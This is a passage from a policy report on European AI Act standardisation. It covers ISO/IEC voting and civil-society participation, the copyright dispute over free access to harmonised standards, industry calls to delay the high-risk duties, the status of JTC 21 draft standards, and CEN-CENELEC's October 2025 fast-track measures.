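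In a hypothetical ballot, 40 countries vote, 18 of them European. Eleven votes against a draft are enough to block it, so the Europeans can block any draft if they vote together. To pass a draft of their own, they need 30 votes, so they have to persuade 12 other countries. Europe therefore could not insist on a definition of risk based on fundamental rights without support from elsewhere.

Consumer groups and unions have no vote in ISO or IEC either. They can join a national delegation or take part through an international organisation with liaison status, which can contribute but not vote. According to Bundesnetzagentur's *AI standardisation*, a page from the German regulator, the national committees mirror the work of both JTC 21 and SC 42. A consumer group with a seat on such a committee could in principle influence both. But the consumer organisation ANEC says consumer representation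 remains limited in many national committees, according to CEN and CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012*. ANEC wants more support for underrepresented groups that take part in ISO or IEC. EU law requires the European standards organisations, but not ISO or IEC, to "encourage and facilitate" participation.

Reliance on SC 42 would make a vote in JTC 21 less valuable. With a vote, ETUC could oppose the adoption of an international text or ask for European changes, but each change would reduce the alignment that was the reason for adopting the text. ETUC would do better to win the argument several years earlier in SC 42, where it would need allies on other continents.

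Industry's answer addresses Europe's influence relative to other regions but not civil society's influence relative to industry. On the latter, BusinessEurope was neutral about whether international standards work is inclusive and balanced. It somewhat agreed with giving European experts from small firms or civil society financial support and training to take part internationally. That is slightly more favourable than its neutral answer on supporting civil-society experts in Europe, although the international question covered small firms and civil society together.

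The associations also accept that other countries' politics can influence international standards. Bitkom (2025) wants Germany and Europe to monitor other countries' economic and political influence on them. BusinessEurope somewhat agreed with an EU system to monitor international work and intervene where necessary to protect EU values. ANEC's factsheet *The Revision of the Standardisation Regulation* takes a similar position, arguing that the EU should decide when ISO/IEC work is appropriate for harmonised standards. However, BusinessEurope would give existing global standards priority, while ANEC would first want to know whether they are suitable.

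### The dispute over copyright

For now, copyright may be a bigger obstacle to reusing international standards than any objection from civil society. According to the consultancy Casus Consulting, ISO and IEC keep the copyright in their original texts when CEN and CENELEC publish European versions. After the March 2024 *Malamud* ruling on public access to harmonised standards, the Commission concluded that free access must extend to harmonised standards derived from international ones. The Commission's interpretation excluded compensation for the standards organisations, according to Kommerskollegium's *Uncertainty in Standardisation*.

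In September 2024, CEN and CENELEC's national members began opening platforms where people could read some of the cited standards, according to the compliance firm IBF Solutions. On 6 December, ISO and IEC sued the Commission. They argue, among other things, that the Commission failed to consult them, according to the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case T-631/24* (2025). They also argue that it never assessed whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosing international standards, as opposed to harmonised ones, or whether disclosure would harm international relations.

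The dispute has severely limited the reuse of international standards. In 2025 Kommerskollegium reported that the Commission had received no harmonised standards based on ISO or IEC texts for citation since March 2024. Even if JTC 21 agreed that an SC 42 standard was perfect for the AI Act, it could be unable to offer it to the Commission. A text written in Europe avoids this problem, so the dispute encourages the "homegrown" standards that Bitkom dislikes. The Brussels Times reported that the October 2026 proposal would allow wider use of outside specifications under defined conditions. This would not help if the owners withheld their specifications.

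The associations propose paying the standards' owners. DIGITALEUROPE suggests a shared-access fund modelled on earlier EU rules for financing universal telephone service. All beneficiaries would contribute, including the Commission. BusinessEurope wants the law to guarantee compensation, paid by legislators. In the consultation, it strongly disagreed with publishing the legally relevant parts of standards free by default, arguing that standards are not designed to be split up and that leaving parts out could create safety problems.

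A judgment of 21 April 2026 strengthened the case for public funding. It concerned an EU directive that prescribes ISO methods for measuring cigarette emissions. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Harmful substances emitted by filter cigarettes* (2026) explains that people must have free access to such standards and that the EU must bear the cost of providing it, particularly where intellectual property rights protect the standards. This is closer to BusinessEurope's proposal than to a fund that companies would help finance. But following a harmonised AI standard is voluntary, so the ruling on costs may not apply to it directly.

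CEN and CENELEC (2026) welcomed the judgment and stressed that the Court had not ruled on whether copyright exists in harmonised standards. The lawsuit by ISO and IEC is a separate case, which In Compliance Magazine still described as ongoing in July 2026. ANEC's position leaves room for a compromise because, according to CEN and CENELEC, it asks for "controlled read-only access" to harmonised standards. This would let a consumer group check the rules without giving everyone a free copy to keep.

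## Industry's calls to delay the AI Act until standards are ready

The AI Act originally set 2 August 2026 as the start of most duties for high-risk systems. By then, the Commission had not cited any standards that companies could use to meet them. The EU had postponed the duties with a law that took effect on 27 July. Industry associations had asked for more time, and they mostly blame the late standards on how the EU requests and assesses them.

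### How late the standards are

The Commission's request of May 2023 gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to adopt the standards, according to *Standards in support of AI Act* (Council of the EU, 2025), a set of slides that JTC 21's secretariat prepared for member states. In September 2024 the two organisations reported "significant delays". The Commission then replaced the request, but sources disagree about the new deadline. *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (European Commission, 2025) sets it at 31 August 2025, ten weeks after the decision, while the slides put it in August 2026. JTC 21 missed both dates for nearly all the standards.

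Drafts also came later than expected. In April 2025, ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) forecast that drafts would start reaching public enquiry that summer, but the first of the requested standards got there in the autumn. The committee planned to send out a draft on logging, transparency and human oversight in January 2026, but split it into three parts and sent out only the part on logging, in late May.

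The table combines status lists from July 2026 with later news on quality management. The lists come from Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) and *AI Act and Standardization* (2026) by Portail Qualité, Luxembourg's standards portal. The expected publication dates come from three catalogue entries: iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282*, *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1*.

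| Standard | Latest reported position | Expected publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Quality management (EN 18286) | Adopted 12 July 2026, cited 14 October 2026 | Published |
| Cybersecurity (prEN 18282) | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 | 12 January 2027 |
| Risk management (prEN 18228) | Public enquiry until 30 July 2026 | 30 March 2027 |
| Logging (prEN 18229-1) | Public enquiry until 20 August 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
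| Bias (prEN 18283) and datasets (prEN 18284) | With the Commission in July; enquiry planned for September 2026 | Not listed |
| Transparency (prEN 18229-2) and human oversight (prEN 18229-3) | In development in July 2026 | Not listed |
| Conformity assessment (prEN 18285) | In development in July 2026 | Not listed |
| Accuracy of computer vision (prEN 18281) | Enquiry over by July 2026; a further vote to come | Not listed |
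| Taxonomy of computer vision tasks (prEN 18288) | Public enquiry until 16 July 2026 | Not listed |

The dates for the quality management standard come from Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026). The standard supports Article 17, on how providers organise their quality management, and the main standards for Articles 9 to 15 are still to come, so CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) exaggerates when it says the standard "changes everything". The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, before the expected publication of the risk management and logging standards, so the Commission will probably have to extend it.

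### The delays that associations requested

In December 2024, Bitkom argued that the time between the publication of the standards and the start of the duties would be too short for companies to develop a product. Companies outside the committee could not read the drafts, so they would have to build their systems without guidance and perhaps redesign them later. In a follow-up paper in May 2025, Bitkom asked for 24 more months for all the high-risk requirements. Bitkom's *Creating Competitive AI Act Standards* summarises that paper in English.

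The European DIGITAL SME Alliance, which represents smaller technology firms, asked the Commission in an undated joint letter, *Help Europe Lead in AI*, to delay enforcement until August 2027 "at a minimum". It also asked that enforcement not start until six months after all relevant standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) were fully operational. It argued that large technology companies have compliance teams to handle legal uncertainty, while small firms have to guess or stop innovating.

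The Alliance wrote in its letter that 15 of the 45 standards "mandated by the AI Act" had been published. This was misleading. The Commission requested standards in ten areas, while JTC 21's full programme also includes adopted international standards and projects such as competence requirements for AI ethicists. The first standard written for the Act itself came out only in July 2026, so the correct number at the time of the letter was zero, which would have made a stronger case for delay.

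Neither request shows what DIGITALEUROPE, BusinessEurope or any large technology firm wanted. BusinessEurope's *Supplementary Paper to the Consultation of the Revision of Regulation 1025/2012* complains at length about late standards but does not ask to postpone the AI Act. The paper responded to a consultation about another law, so the omission does not mean that BusinessEurope opposed a postponement.

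### What the EU adopted

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act. The law firm CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* says the proposal would have started the high-risk duties a fixed time after the Commission confirmed that standards or other support were available. The final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), dropped this trigger and fixed the start dates at the latest ones the proposal allowed.

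| | Listed uses, such as hiring and exams | AI in regulated products |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original date | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Bitkom's request | August 2028 | August 2029 |
| DIGITAL SME Alliance's request | August 2027 or six months after support is ready, whichever is later | No separate date |
| Commission's proposal | Six months after support is ready, by 2 December 2027 at the latest | Twelve months after support is ready, by 2 August 2028 at the latest |
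| Final law | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

Bitkom asked for a 24-month delay and got 16 months for the listed uses and 12 for products. The Alliance got four months more than the minimum it asked for, but its condition was not met, so the duties will apply in December 2027 even if the standard on bias is still a draft. The final law is better for companies than the proposal in one respect, because early standards can no longer bring the duties forward.

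The late standards are one reason given in the law for the delay. Another is that member states were slow to set up their supervisory authorities, so faster work in JTC 21 might not have prevented the delay.

For some systems the postponement will last much longer than 16 months. A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the cut-off date may keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. A later cut-off date lets more systems qualify for this exemption. The exemption matters less for software that developers often redesign, but a simple tool for ranking job applicants could stay on the market, exempt, for years.

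### Was the first timetable realistic?

BusinessEurope takes its figures on how long standards take from the Commission's evaluation of the standardisation system. On average, the Commission needs 1.8 years to prepare a request, the standards bodies need 3.1 years to write the standard, and assessment and citation take about another year.

The AI request already existed in May 2023, so only the last two stages matter here. The Commission had allowed 23 months for work that normally takes 37. Anyone with these averages could have predicted in 2023 that, at average speed, the standards would be ready in late June 2026, about five weeks before the original start date, and cited in mid-2027, almost eleven months after it.

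The new date of December 2027 looks more reasonable, since it falls about five months after the average citation date. But the Act became law only in August 2024, and experts could not be sure of its final wording before then. If we count from then, the average standard would be cited in September 2028, after both new dates.

CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard within about two weeks of the date predicted by the first calculation. The Commission then cited it after three months instead of a year, so slow final assessment was not the problem in this case.

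The schedule for the other standards will be tighter. The risk management and logging standards are each expected to take about eleven or twelve months from the start of public enquiry to publication. If the standards on bias and datasets went to enquiry in September 2026 as planned and take equally long, they will be published in August or September 2027. Citation would take three more months, until around the time the duties begin, leaving companies almost no time to adapt.

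### How much work goes to waste

BusinessEurope also estimates the cost of the system's failures. Between 2013 and 2024 the standards bodies offered the Commission 4,942 standards, and the Commission cited 3,272 of them. BusinessEurope values each of the remaining 1,670 at €1 million, for a total "lost investment" of €1.67 billion.

This estimate is probably too high because it counts uncited standards as worthless, although companies can still use them voluntarily and the Commission may yet cite some of the newer ones. BusinessEurope also gives lower estimates, from about €108 million to €552 million, based on newer cost data. But those data seem to show what one company spends on a standard, so they would understate the total wherever several companies took part.

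A standard can lose most of its value if the EU does not cite it. BusinessEurope describes standards for multi-sensor fire detectors from around 2014 that the EU never cited. Manufacturers could not base their legally required declarations on them, and many left them out. AI providers have no such restriction, so an uncited AI standard could still help them, though it would not give them the presumption of conformity.

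The associations' figures on negative assessments seem to conflict. BusinessEurope reports that 68.7 per cent of standards received a negative assessment from the Commission's consultants between 2018 and 2022, which would leave about 31 per cent without one. DIGITALEUROPE says only 19 per cent of assessments up to mid-2022 were positive. The periods may differ, and one figure may include unfinished or conditional assessments that the other leaves out.

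The two figures could also measure different things, since the consultants can assess the same standard more than once. If 31 of 100 standards had passed immediately and the other 69 had failed twice so far, 69 per cent of the standards would have had a negative assessment, but only 31 of the 169 assessments, or 18 per cent, would be positive. This would reconcile the figures almost exactly, but it is only a possible explanation.

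Most assessments were negative, but about two-thirds of standards were eventually cited, so a negative assessment often delays a standard's citation without preventing it. The figures are also weak evidence about AI standards, because the Commission's own staff assess those.

### Why the work took so long

BusinessEurope's main explanation is that lawmakers left political decisions to technical committees. One working group's record gives this some support. The group agreed unanimously on the quality management draft in October 2025, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). Its risk management draft, which has to address how much risk is acceptable, drew more than 400 requests for reconsideration, the newsletter reported that December. However, many of those requests could have been purely technical.

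The complaint about late requests applies less well to AI. BusinessEurope wants the Commission to issue a preliminary request while a law is still under negotiation, because the law's main requirements "usually do not change significantly". The Commission more or less did this for AI. It asked for standards over a year before the Act became law, but then had to rewrite the request to match the final text, which took until June 2025. The early request may have saved some time, but it did not prevent the delay.

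JTC 21 was also slow to start some of the work. It approved the quality management project only around September 2024, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), 16 months after the request. The standard then took less than two years.

The associations disagree about the Commission's role during drafting. BusinessEurope wants reviewers to comment earlier, so that experts do not spend years on a text that later fails review. Bitkom welcomes early involvement but complains that the Commission's non-technical representatives make some experts reluctant to speak, which can slow progress. Both could be right. When the Commission reviewed the cybersecurity draft in 2025, the drafters had to rewrite much of it, which took months, but they would have lost more time if the Commission had rejected the finished standard.

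Commission officials told JTC 21's meeting in Copenhagen in November 2025 that the delay was mostly due to a shortage of technical expertise. The committee's secretariat added that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, and that many of the experts had never drafted a standard before. These explanations are compatible. More than 300 experts attended the committee's Stavanger meeting in May 2025, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*, but the group writing the dataset standard was still asking for contributions six months later.

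There is little evidence that civil society slowed the committee down. The closest is the secretariat's remark that including "various stakeholder views" takes time, but those stakeholders also include companies, researchers and more than 20 national delegations. SBS, one of the four Annex III organisations, convenes the working group that finished first. Settling the question would require knowing who filed each comment and how long it took to resolve, but JTC 21 keeps its working documents confidential.

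Some critics suspect that companies benefit from the delay. Companies had a motive to slow the drafting, since they gained at least a year without the duties and a larger exemption for existing products. They may also have had the means, if the complainant in the European Ombudsman's inquiry was right that big technology companies prevail in the process. But a motive is not evidence that anyone deliberately did so. Delay also causes problems for companies, especially small ones that cannot see the drafts.

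### The shortcuts of October 2025

On 30 September 2025, CEN and CENELEC's technical boards, which oversee all their committees, stopped JTC 21 from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. Two weeks later they adopted two controversial measures, which CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. A small group of already active experts would finish the six most delayed drafts, and a standard that passed its public enquiry could skip the formal vote. The boards aimed to have the standards available by the last quarter of 2026.

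Some of the strongest objections came from within the committee. The leaders of several AI standards projects asked for the consensus process to be reinstated, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They argued that giving the drafts to handpicked experts broke the organisations' internal rules and the basic principles of standardisation. Several committee members also warned of "serious unintended consequences", CMS reported. JTC 21's chair then drew up a plan to carry out the measures while taking these concerns into account.

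CEN and CENELEC said they had consulted the Annex III organisations and that the process remained inclusive. Anyone could still comment during the public enquiry. The working groups would see each draft before it went out, but "for information and final comments", which gives them less influence than writing it would.

Skipping the formal vote could affect outsiders even more. If a draft passed its enquiry, the committee would address the comments only in the next version of the standard. A consumer group could point out a serious gap in the bias standard, persuade everyone that it was right, and still see the first edition published unchanged. To prevent that, it would have to persuade enough national bodies to vote against the draft, which is much harder than getting a sentence corrected.

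The measures narrowed consultation on paper, but the effect in practice seems to have been smaller so far. The quality management standard went through a formal vote after all, and in July 2026 JTC 21 was working through comments on the computer vision standard before another ballot. The push for speed did affect content in one case, when the risk management group set aside contributions for a catalogue of AI risks to finish its main standard sooner. The group planned to return to them in 2026.

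The measures also failed to meet their target. Most of the main standards are not due until 2027.

### Deadlines and common specifications

BusinessEurope opposes fixed deadlines for the drafting stage because standards differ so much in difficulty. It cites the 2011 impact assessment, which rejected the idea and found that deadlines could make standards bodies refuse complex requests and lead to rushed meetings and worse standards. More frequent meetings would also strain small firms and civil society. A two-year limit could add €150,000 to €200,000 to the cost of a standard, and industry would pay nearly all of it.

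The AI request supports part of this argument. It set deadlines, but the standards were still late. When CEN and CENELEC finally hurried, they did so partly by reducing consultation. However, BusinessEurope would accept a fast-track procedure that protected quality and inclusiveness, and the Commission's October 2026 proposal would set clearer deadlines anyway.

BusinessEurope accepts common specifications, which the Commission adopts itself, only as a fallback under strict conditions. It objects that the Commission keeps trying to loosen these conditions in new laws, and that the law on the European Health Data Space gives common specifications priority over standards. BusinessEurope argues on grounds of quality and speed, but industry would lose much of the influence it has through the standards bodies if the Commission could easily write the rules itself.

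BusinessEurope cites the common specifications for reprocessing single-use medical devices, which took nearly three years from the first consultation of the responsible committee in October 2017 to publication in August 2020. It considers this almost as long as a harmonised standard takes. But it compares the whole process for the common specifications with only the drafting stage of a harmonised standard. Assessment and citation take about another year, so the common specifications would have been more than a year faster than the average harmonised standard. One example from medical devices also cannot show how long the Commission would need to produce common specifications for AI.

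BusinessEurope's other example is the Code of Practice, which it calls the quickest alternative route to a presumption of conformity. But Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 states that such codes do not grant that presumption. Common specifications are therefore the more relevant fallback if the bias standard is not ready by December 2027. To have them ready by then, the Commission would probably need to start well before it knows whether JTC 21 will finish the standard.
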